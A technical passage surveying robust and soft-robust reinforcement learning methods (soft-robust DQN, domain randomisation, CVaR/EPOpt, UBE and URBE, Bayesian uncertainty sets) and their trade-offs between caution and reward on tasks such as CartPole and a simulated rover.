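In the two-door example, the nominal value is 1 and the rectangular worst case is 0.25. With α = 0.3, the opponent can't push the value below 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.475, which is more than the safe option's 0.3. In the crossing example, the nominal value is 0.914 and the worst case is 0.018, so the minimum is 0.287. If the opponent pushes the value down that far, the agent still refuses to cross, but it would cross with α = 0.32. The rule reduces the agent's caution but doesn't remove it, and a small change in α can change the agent's choice.

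For problems small enough to solve with a table, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It runs ordinary value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, to get Q_nominal.
2. It runs robust value iteration to get Q_worst, and computes the minimum for every state and action.
3. It repeats the robust updates with a separate radius for each state and action. If a value falls below its minimum, the radius there shrinks.
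4. It changes the radii more slowly than the values, so that the values can settle in between.

Mixing the two tables of values would be easier, but the mixture generally does not satisfy the Bellman equation for any possible dynamics. The slower procedure guarantees only a solution that is stable against small changes, which may not be the best one.

Schott and colleagues compared three methods on a grid without randomness. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 1 for reaching the top-left corner. Certain cells along the way end the episode with a reward of −1. The discount factor was 0.999, and the uncertainty set was fairly large and used a Sinkhorn-type distance between next states.

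| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | Plans for the nominal dynamics alone |
| Robust value iteration | Avoids the path to the goal |
| Reward-preserving version, α = 0.3 | Reaches the goal while still allowing for changed dynamics |

This example uses one small map where the algorithm knows the dynamics, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would help a DQN. In their deep-learning experiments, Schott and colleagues disturbed only the observations. They fine-tuned a soft actor-critic agent on a simulated running task, and α = 0.7 gave the best results over a range of disturbance strengths. They leave deep-learning tests with changed dynamics to future work.

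The method also still depends on a sensible uncertainty set. If the set is so large that every action has the same worst-case value, the minimum is the nominal value rescaled, and Schott and colleagues prove that the nominal policy is then optimal again. The agent may learn to recover from disturbances, but training does not favor a safer route.

### When caution is worth its price

Zouitine and colleagues write that the choice between average and worst-case performance depends on how critical the application is. One of their examples is a controller that has to stabilise aircraft of different shapes and masses. It can be reasonable to give up some reward to avoid a permanent failure.

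Suppose a single irreplaceable machine faces the crossing once a day, with the nominal risk of 0.5% per move. If it always crosses, it succeeds about 10.6 times on average before it is lost. If it always refuses and takes the safe 0.3, its average total reward is higher from the 34th day onwards, even under the nominal dynamics. A standard DQN could learn this too, provided its training episodes covered many days and its discount factor was close to 1.

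Worst-case training has an added benefit when nobody knows the risk and a single failure would end any chance of measuring it. If the 20% model is a real possibility, losing 0.61 of expected reward under the 0.5% model may be justified. This argument does not apply to the doors, where refusing protects the agent only against a building that cannot exist.

It also assumes that a safe option is available. In CartPole the agent has to push left or right at every step, and a push that guards against a very long pole may be wrong for the actual pole.

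## Can averaging over possible dynamics avoid the excess caution?

In the 18-move crossing, a robust agent refuses to cross however unlikely the dangerous model is, because a minimum ignores probabilities. An average takes them into account. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, give every model in the uncertainty set a fixed weight and look for the policy with the best weighted average. For discounted returns, this soft-robust objective is

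max over π of ( w₁ × R(π, P₁) + w₂ × R(π, P₂) + … )

where the weights add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one model gives ordinary training for that model, while shifting weight to the harmful models makes the agent more cautious.

### The soft-robust target

A soft-robust DQN acts under the nominal model and, like RTD-DQN, computes the next state s'ᵢ under each alternative model i. It then replaces the minimum in the robust target with the weighted average:

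y = r + γ × sum over i of ( wᵢ × max over a' of Q(s'ᵢ, a') )

In the earlier example, the three next states were worth 95, 90 and 60, the reward was 1 and γ was 0.99. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average value of 86.5 and a target of about 86.6, which is between the standard target of 95.05 and the robust target of 60.4.

The second action in that example led to states worth 80, 78 and 76, so its soft-robust target is 78.8. The soft-robust DQN ranks the first action higher, as a standard DQN does, whereas a robust DQN ranks the second higher. The soft-robust ranking would reverse if the third model's weight rose above about 46% while the other two weights stayed in a five-to-three ratio.

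### A new pole at every step, or at every episode

A standard DQN would learn from the same average target as the soft-robust DQN if its simulator redrew the pole length at every step. A given state and action would then lead to s'ᵢ with probability wᵢ, so the mean of the standard targets would equal the soft-robust target. The two agents would estimate the same values from different experience, since the soft-robust DQN acts only under the nominal model.

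The soft-robust DQN is therefore trained as if the pole changed length 50 times a second, while the objective averages over poles that each keep one length. Derman and colleagues prove that a single averaged model is enough, but their proof assumes independent weights for each state and treats every visit to a state as a fresh draw of the dynamics.

This assumption can change the agent's choice. Suppose the 0.5% and 20% risks in the crossing are equally likely. If the risk stays fixed, the agent gets across 47% of the time on average, which is better than the safe payoff of 0.3. If the risk is redrawn at each move, every move has a 10.25% chance of failure and the agent gets across only 14% of the time. A soft-robust DQN would therefore refuse to cross, which is too cautious even by its own objective. It refuses once the dangerous model has a weight above about 31%, although crossing remains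 the better choice up to about 69%.

Averaging can also overestimate the value. With ten doors and equal weights, every door in the averaged model jams 5% of the time, which gives a value of 0.60, but the true value is 0.5 under every model.

Domain randomisation draws the physical parameters for each episode, keeps them fixed while the agent plays, and updates the network in the usual way. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for robust agents, describes the aim as maximising the average return over a fixed distribution on the uncertainty set. The method needs a simulator with adjustable parameters, but it never has to repeat an action from the same state under several models.

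Domain randomisation gives a DQN the right average chance of completing the crossing. About 10% of agents fail at the first move, most of them in dangerous episodes. By the eleventh move, 90% of the agents still crossing are in safe episodes, so the average risk of that move in the replay buffer has fallen to about 2.5%. Multiplying the chances of surviving each move gives the average of 47%. The network never observes the risk, but the data from each point on the crossing reflect which models let an agent get that far. The benefit may be smaller in CartPole, where poles of every length pass through nearly upright states.

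### The startup, the teaching job and the pole

Derman and colleagues first tested soft-robustness on a problem in which the agent makes one choice. It can found a startup, take a teaching job or follow an intermediate plan. All three have the same probability of success, which is 0.8 in the nominal model, and the uncertainty set contains 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The weights in their main test give an average success probability of 0.368. The expected rewards below are calculated from the rewards they list.

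| Action | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Expected, nominal | Expected, weighted average | Expected, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 100,000 | −100,000 | 60,000 | −26,400 | −80,000 |
| Intermediate | 5,000 | −100 | 3,980 | 1,777 | 410 |
| Teaching | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 | 736 | 200 |

The agents trained for 3,000 episodes with an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates. Under the nominal model, the ordinary agent earned the most reward, followed by the soft-robust agent and then the robust agent. When success became unlikely, the ordinary agent earned less than the other two. The robust agent's reward stayed stable but was lower than the soft-robust agent's.

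An exact max-min agent would choose the intermediate plan here, just as the soft-robust agent should. Teaching has a higher expected reward than that plan only if the probability of success is below about 3%, and it is not that low in any model in the set. The robust agent's lower reward must therefore come from how it learned, or from a difference between the listed rewards and those in the experiment, so it is not a fair measure of the reward lost by using the max-min objective.

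Derman and colleagues compared a standard, a robust and a soft-robust DQN on CartPole. They drew five pole lengths from a bell curve centred on the nominal length of 0.3. They trained each agent for 3,000 episodes and tested it for 600 episodes at each length. The standard DQN did well near the nominal length and worse at extreme lengths, while the robust DQN's reward was stable. The soft-robust DQN beat the robust one near the nominal length and beat the standard one on longer poles.

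This result depends on the weights. Derman and colleagues drew them at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, rather than estimating how likely each length was. With a second set of weights, the soft-robust DQN performed much like the robust one, so the balance between caution and reward in the first test was partly due to luck. Random weights can be very uneven. If all combinations are equally likely, one of five models gets more than half the weight in 31% of draws.

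In the third test, agents applied continuous forces to swing up a pendulum. The uncertainty set contained ten masses around a nominal value of 2, and training lasted 5,000 episodes. The ordinary agent's reward dropped suddenly as the mass changed, the robust agent solved the task less well but more steadily, and the soft-robust agent again fell between the two. Because rewards varied so much, Derman and colleagues scored each agent by its best 200-episode average out of 800 test episodes, which can leave out the failures that matter most in a test of robustness.

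### Robust and soft-robust agents on nine tasks

Mankowitz and colleagues included a soft-robust agent in their 2019 experiments on continuous control, weighting the three models in each uncertainty set equally. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes. On parameter values that none of the agents had trained on, the soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one in every task except Cheetah, a running task, but it did not beat the robust agent in any of the nine tasks.

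The choice of test values favoured the robust agent. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the nominal length was 0.5 metres, the uncertainty set contained 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and the test lengths were 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres. The soft-robust agent put a third of its weight on the 0.5-metre pole, which was far shorter than any in the test. With test lengths from 0.5 to 1.9 metres, the soft-robust agent did better than the robust one for small changes but fell behind as the pole got longer. Both were competitive with the ordinary agent at the nominal length, so worst-case training did little harm there.

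*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also found little sign of excess caution. Its worst-case agent performed almost equally well across a range of masses in all but one task.

The comparison with domain randomisation is harder to explain. On the pole and pendulum tasks, the soft-robust and robust agents both did significantly better than domain randomisation trained on the same three models. Domain randomisation improved when Mankowitz and colleagues gave it 100 versions of the pendulum, but it still did not beat the robust agent trained on three.

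The soft-robust agent and domain randomisation both average over models, but their results differ. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that domain randomisation averages the errors from different environments, while the soft-robust method averages the next-state values inside one target. But for the same state, action and set of next states, averaging three squared errors moves the prediction towards the mean of the three targets, exactly as the averaged target does. The difference is more likely to come from the states in which the agents gather experience, or from the implicit redrawing of the dynamics, which acts like extra noise and may favour policies with a wider margin for error. Nobody tested either explanation in these experiments.

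The performance of domain randomisation depends heavily on its set-up. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), domain randomisation did much worse than expected on a running task because the agent exploited part of the parameter range and remained brittle elsewhere. With a better choice of parameters, it was the most robust method. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) reports that choosing the parameters and their ranges takes expert knowledge, and that training was slower because one policy had to work in very different environments.

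Averaging does not always remove caution either. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that domain randomisation often produces "inefficient or conservative policies". The ground vehicle with unknown cargo, for example, may have to drive slowly whether it is loaded or empty.

### From the average to the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean over the worst fraction α of cases. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

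Suppose the dangerous model in the crossing has a probability of 10%. With α = 0.5, only the worst half of the probability counts, so the dangerous model makes up 20% of that half. The value of crossing is 0.2 × 0.018 + 0.8 × 0.914 = 0.73, and the agent crosses. It refuses if α is below about 0.15, because the dangerous model then makes up more than 69% of the probability that counts.

A DQN could use the same scale inside its target by averaging only the worst α share of next-state values. For the two actions in the earlier example, the targets would be:

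| α | First action (95, 90, 60) | Second action (80, 78, 76) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (soft-robust) | 86.6 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.2 or less (robust) | 60.4 | 76.2 |

The preferred action changes at α = 0.47. But this target would select the worst share again at every step, so its pessimism would accumulate as it does in a robust DQN.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, avoid this by applying CVaR to whole episodes. Each iteration of their algorithm has three steps:

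1. It draws 240 sets of physical parameters and plays one episode with each.
2. It ranks the episodes by total reward and keeps the worst α share.
3. It updates the policy using only those episodes.

With α = 1, this is domain randomisation. A smaller α concentrates training on the models that the current policy handles badly, but with only one episode per model, training also concentrates on episodes that went badly by chance. In the crossing with α = 0.5, using one episode per model lowers the value from 0.73 to 0.65, because 9% of attempts fail even under the safe model.

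Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. They varied its body mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of its joints, then measured the return over a grid of parameter values. They trained the policies with TRPO, an algorithm for continuous actions, so these agents are not DQNs.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
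| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many models, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Many models, α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Many models, α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Many models, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many models, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Averaging over many models nearly doubled the mean return compared with training on one model, but the robot still did badly under some dynamics. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1, which gives more weight to bad models, more than doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by only 5%. Lowering it further to 0.05, the most pessimistic setting, reduced the mean and the median and brought almost no benefit in the worst cases.

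Training EPOpt with a small α from the start also made learning unstable, because penalising bad episodes limited the exploration needed to find good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore delayed the cautious training by using α = 1 for the first 100 of 200 iterations.

*Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a simpler way to combine averaging with pessimism. The agent trains with domain randomisation, but its loss penalises overestimates more than underestimates, so its predictions settle below the average target. Only the loss function changes, so the method would be easy to add to a DQN. But the loss responds to any variation in the targets, so it also makes the agent cautious about ordinary randomness in a known environment.

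### Can an average hide a catastrophe?

Suppose that, of 100 equally likely models, one policy scores 200 under 99 and 0 under the other, while a second policy scores 195 under all of them. The averages are 198 and 195, so a soft-robust agent prefers the first policy, even though it fails completely under one model. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that this can be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance even in environments with little weight in the average, and where engineers cannot test the agent sufficiently beforehand.

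One reply is that the rewards are wrong if they understate the harm of failure. In CartPole, dropping the pole only ends the episode, so the reward does not distinguish a harmless fall from one that destroys the machine. If failure under the hundredth model scored below −300 instead of 0, the safer policy would have the higher average. Averaging works this way in the startup problem, where a large enough penalty for failure rules out an action that is excellent under the nominal model.

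This reply requires someone to assign the catastrophe a penalty and a probability. If the true probability is 1% but the designer's weight is 0.01%, the penalty would have to be about a hundred times larger to have the same effect. Max-min training requires neither number, but the designer still has to decide whether to include the catastrophic model in the set. CVaR helps if the catastrophe makes up a substantial part of the worst α share. With α = 0.1, a catastrophic model with 1% probability makes up 10% of that share.

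Data from the target environment can improve the weights. EPOpt raises the probability of parameters that fit the motion observed there. In one test, the initial distribution was far from the target robot's true mass and friction, but EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes with that robot, which was itself simulated. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes starting from scratch. The 11 episodes exclude EPOpt's many practice episodes with other parameters.

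Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined how the best method depends on the amount of data in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. In their problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the controller minimizes a penalty that grows with the squares of the state and action. They estimated the unknown dynamics from N experiments and compared three designs. The first treats the estimate as exact, much as a standard DQN treats its nominal model. The second optimizes average performance over a region of plausible dynamics around the estimate, and the third optimizes performance under the worst dynamics in that region.

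Fujinami and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the extra cost caused by not knowing the dynamics shrinks in proportion to 1/N for all three designs. The first two reach the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The bound for the worst-case design is looser, and experiments suggest that it does learn less efficiently. But with little data, the worst-case design did better because it could stabilise the system from a rough estimate. They conjecture that averaging falls between the other two in how much data it needs before it works reliably, and their experiments support this.

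In this problem, a controller that fails to stabilise the system has infinite cost, so even a small probability of instability makes the average cost infinite. CartPole's rewards are bounded, so averaging can hide a rare failure there. The region of plausible dynamics also shrinks as data come in, unlike a fixed list of pole lengths.

The worst-case design is also less cautious than a robust DQN, because it minimises the largest shortfall against the best controller for each model rather than maximising the lowest return. In the crossing, refusing falls short by 0.61 if the risk is low, while crossing falls short by only 0.28 if the risk is high. An agent that minimised the largest shortfall would therefore cross, even though it also prepares for the worst case and assigns no weights to the models.

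## Can the agent's own uncertainty decide how cautious it is?

In all the methods so far, a person chooses how cautious the agent should be by setting a list of models, a radius, a set of weights or the fraction α in CVaR. The agent's caution could instead depend on its own experience, so that it is more cautious where it has less experience.

Bayesian statistics gives the agent a way to measure its uncertainty. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible dynamics, and revises it after every transition. The revised distribution is called the posterior. Suppose a gamble either succeeds or fails, and the prior treats every success probability as equally likely. After 8 successes in 10 tries, the posterior for the success probability has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. After 800 successes in 1,000 tries, the standard deviation is 0.013.

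However, the posterior describes only the dynamics that produced the data. After thousands of episodes with a 0.75-metre pole, the agent has almost no doubt about that pole, but it has learned nothing about whether the next one will be longer. An agent whose caution came from the posterior alone would behave like a standard DQN after enough training.

### The Uncertainty Bellman Equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, wanted agents to explore more efficiently than by taking a random action now and then. Their agent tries actions whose values it is unsure of, and measures this uncertainty by the posterior variance of the Q-value. An action's value can be uncertain because its immediate result is uncertain, or because the values of later states are. The Uncertainty Bellman Equation (UBE) adds the two:

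u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² × (average of u(s', a') over next states and actions)

The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The local uncertainty ν covers the reward and the transition from this state and action. For the transition, it is

Q_max² × sum over s' of ( posterior variance of P(s' | s, a) / posterior mean of P(s' | s, a) )

where Q_max is the largest possible Q-value. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the true posterior variance. The proof assumes a fixed policy, bounded rewards and a task in which no state recurs within an episode.

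The UBE adds variances, whereas many earlier methods added standard deviations. In one of the paper's examples, one action gives a single uncertain reward, and another leads through a chain of states whose small rewards add up to an equally uncertain total. The UBE gives both actions the same uncertainty. With ten states in the chain, adding standard deviations makes the second action look √10, or about 3.2, times as uncertain as it is. In a simulation where the first action was better, an agent that added standard deviations took much longer to learn this.

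To choose an action, the agent adds random noise to each value and takes the highest result:

score of a = Q(s, a) + β × ζ × √u(s, a)

Here ζ is a fresh draw for each action from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is a scale the researchers choose. An action's score barely changes between draws if the agent knows the action well, but it can rise or fall a lot if the agent is uncertain.

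This rule improved on DQN's usual random exploration in 51 of 57 Atari games. The median score rose from 79% to 95% of a human expert's, and a version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at once reached 126%. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the method a heuristic when it uses a deep network, because several assumptions of the proof then fail. Each game's rules stayed the same throughout, so the better exploration doesn't show that the method is robust to changed dynamics.

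### Adding the worst case

In a 2019 paper, Derman and colleagues combined this idea with worst-case training to get the Uncertainty Robust Bellman Equation (URBE). For problems small enough for a table, it works as follows.

1. **Posterior.** For each state and action, the agent keeps a Dirichlet distribution over the next-state probabilities and updates it by counting the transitions it observes.
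2. **Posterior uncertainty set.** The set is centred on the posterior mean. It contains all distributions whose probabilities differ from the mean by at most ψ in total, which is a total variation distance of ψ/2.
3. **Robust values.** The agent solves the robust Bellman equation for this set.
4. **Variance.** It computes an upper bound w on the variance of the robust values. The recursion is the same as for u, except that it averages over next states using the expected worst-case probabilities.
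5. **Action.** It treats each robust value as a bell curve with variance w, and chooses an action by adding noise as above.

The last step approximates the posterior with a bell curve. Posteriors generally approach this shape as data accumulate, so the approximation is least reliable early in training, when the agent's uncertainty matters most.

New data move the set's centre, but its radius ψ stays fixed. With ψ = 0.2, the gamble that succeeded 8 times in 10 has a posterior mean of 0.75 and a worst case of 0.65. After 800 successes in 1,000, the mean is 0.80 and the worst case is 0.70. The agent is almost certain of the success probability but still subtracts 0.1. Derman and colleagues keep ψ fixed because the smallest suitable radius for a moving centre would be hard to compute. So even in the table version, the agent's uncertainty affects how much it explores but not how wide a set it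 guards against.

### The DQN version

Solving a robust problem in every episode is too slow for larger tasks. DQN-URBE therefore uses a fixed list of models, like RTD-DQN, instead of the posterior set. Its network has two output heads. One predicts the robust Q-values and the other predicts w. Neither head's errors change the other's weights.

A network can't count visits to each state, because it rarely meets exactly the same state twice. DQN-URBE uses an estimate from O'Donoghue and colleagues based on φ(s), the activity in the network's last hidden layer. For each action a, it keeps a matrix Σ that summarises the φ vectors of the states where the agent took that action. The estimated inverse of the visit count is

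1/n ≈ φᵀΣφ

Suppose φ has two entries and Σ starts as the identity matrix. After nine visits to a state with φ = (1, 0), the uncertainty estimate for that state has fallen from 1 to 0.1. The estimate is still 1 for an unrelated state with φ = (0, 1), and it is 0.68 for a partly similar state with φ = (0.6, 0.8). Visiting a state therefore also makes the agent less uncertain about similar states.

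Each step of DQN-URBE then has four parts:

1. The agent observes the next state s', adds noise of size β√w to the robust value of each action there, and picks the action a' with the highest score.
2. The uncertainty head moves towards the target φᵀΣφ + γ² × w(s', a').
3. The other head learns from the robust target, using the worst model on the fixed list.
4. The algorithm updates Σ with φ(s), which lowers the estimated uncertainty for similar states.

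In the 18-move crossing, a robust agent whose list includes the 20% model values crossing at 0.018 and refusing at 0.3. Suppose √w is 0.6 for crossing and zero for refusing. With β = 0.5, the value Derman and colleagues used, the noise makes the agent step forward about 17% of the time. Once √w for crossing falls to 0.2, the agent steps forward only 0.2% of the time. The noise does not remove the 20% model from the list, so the robust value does not change.

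DQN-URBE and a robust DQN with the same list learn the same robust values, so any difference in how they act after training must come from the remaining noise or from errors in the learned values. According to the conclusion of the 2019 paper, URBE "implicitly modifies the uncertainty set online", but in the deep version only the exploration adapts.

The formulas don't support Derman and colleagues' further claim that the variance term "detects changes in the level of adversity". For a Dirichlet posterior, the sum in the local uncertainty simplifies to (k − 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of possible next states and N is the number of visits plus the prior's counts. The outcomes of those visits don't affect it. If an action that has always succeeded starts to fail, its local uncertainty keeps falling with each visit. The feature-based estimate also doesn't depend on outcomes. A change in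 the dynamics can raise the agent's uncertainty only indirectly, by taking the agent to unfamiliar states or changing the network's features.

The variance bound does not carry over to the deep version either. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that states can recur in these tasks, that the policy keeps changing, and that a network only approximates the solution for w. They defend the method by its results on two small tasks.

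### A gamble with changing odds

The first experiment used the table version of URBE on a problem with seven states. One action always gives a reward of 0.14, and three others are gambles that lead to a reward of 1 or to nothing. Derman and colleagues set the probability of winning to 0.001, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in turn, without telling the agents. A robust agent whose uncertainty set covered all the possible odds always took the sure reward. URBE collected more reward, averaged over ten runs, than an agent that explored with the UBE but did not guard against the worst case.

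If the four phases are equally long, always playing safe averages 0.14 per episode, always gambling averages 0.45, and switching perfectly between them averages 0.495. An agent with no model of uncertainty could therefore get 91% of the maximum by always gambling, so beating the robust agent is weak evidence that URBE adapts well. URBE's lead over the UBE agent is more informative, because both agents explore.

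The posterior also pools data from all phases as if the odds had never changed. Suppose the agent gambles 100 times in the first phase and never wins. If the odds then rise to 0.8, it needs about 22 more gambles before its overall success rate exceeds 0.14. If it instead starts with 100 gambles at odds of 0.8 and the odds drop to 0.1, its overall rate falls below 0.14 only after another 1,650 gambles. The agent loses only 0.04 on average in each of those gambles, but it would lose much more if a sudden danger carried a large penalty.

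### The Mars rover

In the second experiment, a rover had to cross a 10-by-10 grid within 200 steps. It started in a random cell near the top left, and the goal was in the bottom right corner. Each move towards the goal carried a risk p of ending the episode with a penalty, and every step gave a small negative reward. The agents trained for 3,000 episodes at p = 0.005. The uncertainty set contained 15 values of p drawn at random between 0 and 1.

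| Agent | At the training risk of 0.5% | At higher risks |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Did well | Lost much of its reward |
| DQN with UBE exploration | Did well | Did worse than robust DQN above 20% |
| Robust DQN | Never reached the goal | Stable, because it avoided moving towards the goal |
| DQN-URBE | Earned a high reward | Lost less than DQN with UBE |

The robust DQN refused to cross the grid, as its set of models implies it should. The highest of 15 random risks averages about 94%, and no sensible agent would cross at that risk. DQN-URBE drew on the same kind of set but crossed successfully. Exploration does not change the worst model in the set, so noise or learning errors probably overrode the worst-case values.

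The rover cannot observe the risk, and its first failure ends the episode, so it cannot adjust its behaviour along the way. If the standard DQN already takes a shortest route, another agent can do better at high risks only by sometimes staying put, which lowers its reward at low risks. An agent that chose at random, at the start of each episode, whether to copy the standard or the robust DQN would also earn an average reward between theirs. Derman and colleagues did not test such an agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether estimates of uncertainty produced a better compromise than random choice would.

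They also ran 100 episodes at a risk of 20% and mapped the cells that two of the agents visited. DQN-URBE reached the goal, which they take as a sign that it is more robust than the UBE agent. But a trip from corner to corner takes 18 moves, and at this risk any agent completes it only 1.8% of the time. Starting closer improves the odds somewhat, but the difference on the map may still come from a few lucky episodes.

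### CartPole and a new pole during training

For CartPole, Derman and colleagues drew the 15 pole lengths in the uncertainty set from a bell curve centred on the nominal 0.75. They trained each agent for 4,000 episodes, then tested it for 200 episodes on various lengths. The robust DQN's reward stayed fairly steady as the length changed but was too low at the nominal length. The DQN with UBE exploration was the most sensitive to changes in length. DQN-URBE scored best both at the nominal length and at longer ones.

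This result is stronger than the rover result because DQN-URBE did not sacrifice reward in one condition to gain it in another. Better exploration may have helped its network learn more accurate values. In CartPole, the agent can still play well under the worst model in the set, so following the robust values doesn't lead it to give up, unlike in the rover task.

The robust DQN also visited a smaller range of cart positions and pole angles than DQN-URBE. Derman and colleagues suggest this may explain the robust DQN's excess caution. Staying in a narrow range can be reasonable, since a nearly upright pole has the most room for error, but it becomes a problem if the agent never learns to recover from a larger lean.

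In a final test, the pole's length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 after both robust agents had converged, and training continued. DQN-URBE had learned more slowly than the robust DQN at first, but it recovered much faster from the change and reached the maximum reward, while the robust DQN never got back to its best score.

The paper lists a final random-action rate of 0.00001 for CartPole. If the robust DQN also used this rate, it was taking about one random action every 500 full-length episodes by the time the pole changed. It may have failed to recover because it had almost stopped exploring. Testing a robust DQN that kept taking a random action one time in twenty would help check this. The test also omitted the UBE agent, so it is unclear whether the worst-case target contributed to the recovery.

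The test does show that continued exploration can help an agent relearn. But DQN-URBE recovered by training further in the changed environment. An agent with fixed weights could not recover this way, and a physical machine might not survive the failures during that training.

### Sets that tighten with data

Other methods use the posterior to change the set itself. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, start from a fixed batch of recorded transitions and look for a policy with a reliable lower limit on its return. The usual approach builds a set that contains the true dynamics with high probability. Without a prior, the summed differences in probability may be as large as

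√( (2/n) × log(S × A × 2^S / δ) )

where n is the number of observations of the state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With five states, one action, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, this radius is 0.40. The worst case can then move a fifth of the probability to the worst state, even after 100 observations.

Petrik and Russell's first improvement is to draw samples from the posterior and find the smallest radius that covers enough of them. Their second, an algorithm called RSVF, requires only that the worst case in the set be low enough for the values the agent uses, so the set doesn't have to contain the true dynamics. For example, if two next states are equally valuable, uncertainty about how probability divides between them doesn't affect the return, and there is no need to guard against it.

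These values depend on the set, so the algorithm alternates between updating the values and updating the set. It solves the robust problem, uses posterior samples to make a cautious estimate of the average next-state value for each state and action, and builds the smallest set that is at least as cautious as those estimates. It repeats these steps until the set is safe for the newest values. This may never happen, in which case the algorithm can fall back on the wider posterior sets.

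In a test with a single transition and 95% confidence, the lower limit should be wrong about 5% of the time. RSVF's limit was wrong about that often, but the limits from the two wider kinds of set were never wrong, so they were too cautious. In two full decision problems, a river-swimming task and the control of a growing population, RSVF gave tighter limits than the other sets. But its limits were never wrong there, so it was still too cautious. An earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), attributes this partly to rectangularity and to requiring very high confidence in every state at once.

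These tests measured how accurate the guaranteed return was but did not directly measure how well the policies performed. The method also needs a table of states and assumes that one fixed model produced all the data, so it cannot be applied directly to a DQN balancing a new pole.

In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) let the agent's degree of caution change as it learns. They object to methods that add an exploration bonus to robust values, because the bonus is largest early in training, when it can outweigh the caution. The same objection applies to the noise in DQN-URBE.

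Their agent instead uses a quantile of the posterior for the average next-state value. A low quantile is pessimistic, the median is roughly neutral and a high quantile is optimistic. For the gamble with 8 successes in 10, the 10% quantile is about 0.58, well below the mean of 0.75. With 800 successes in 1,000, it is about 0.78, close to the mean of 0.80. They prove that the effect of a fixed quantile shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data.

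The algorithm starts with a low quantile, which makes the agent cautious while it knows little. It raises the quantile over time, sooner for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent explores once it knows more. Song and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. However, their proof compares the agent only with the best policy for the environment in which it is learning.

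*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method with the same limit. The posterior converges to the dynamics of the training environment, and the policy becomes nearly optimal there. Caution that fades in this way protects against errors from limited data, but it doesn't prepare the agent for a longer pole unless another part of the method represents that possibility.

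With a fixed dataset, the posterior may never become that certain. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds sets that make value estimates more cautious in poorly covered regions than in well-covered ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead averages over the posterior, using several learned models whose disagreement measures uncertainty. For any policy, the average value across these models is at least as high as the worst-case value.

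### A radius that changes during training

Most robust methods still use a hand-picked radius. In CartPole, Ghosh and colleagues found that raising the radius of a total variation set from 0.2 to 0.6 improved returns by about 50 to 150% when the pole's length changed. Using a larger network to compute the worst case improved them by about 100 to 250%. A low score can therefore result from a poor estimate of the worst case as well as from a badly chosen radius.

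In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) argue that a large uncertainty set can overwhelm an agent that has not yet learned the task, while a small one leaves it fragile. Their method, DR-SPCRL, starts with a small KL set and automatically enlarges it towards a target radius as training allows.

The method uses the number λ from the dual formula for the KL set. At its best value, λ is the rate at which the worst case falls as the radius grows. In the earlier example with next states worth 100 and 0, λ was 117 at a radius of 0.05. Raising the radius by 0.001 would therefore lower the worst-case value by about 0.117. DR-SPCRL trains a network to predict λ and updates the radius ρ by

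ρ ← ρ − η × ( γ/(1 − γ) × (average λ) + 2α × (ρ − ρ_target) )

where η is a step size and α sets the strength of the pull towards the target. The radius grows when extra robustness is cheap and shrinks when it is expensive. The two forces balance at

ρ = ρ_target − γ/(1 − γ) × (average λ) / (2α)

With γ = 0.99, a target of 1 and an average λ of 0.01, the radius settles at about 0.5 when α = 1 and at 0.95 when α = 10. So the agent may finish training much less robust than its designer asked for, and α largely determines how much less.

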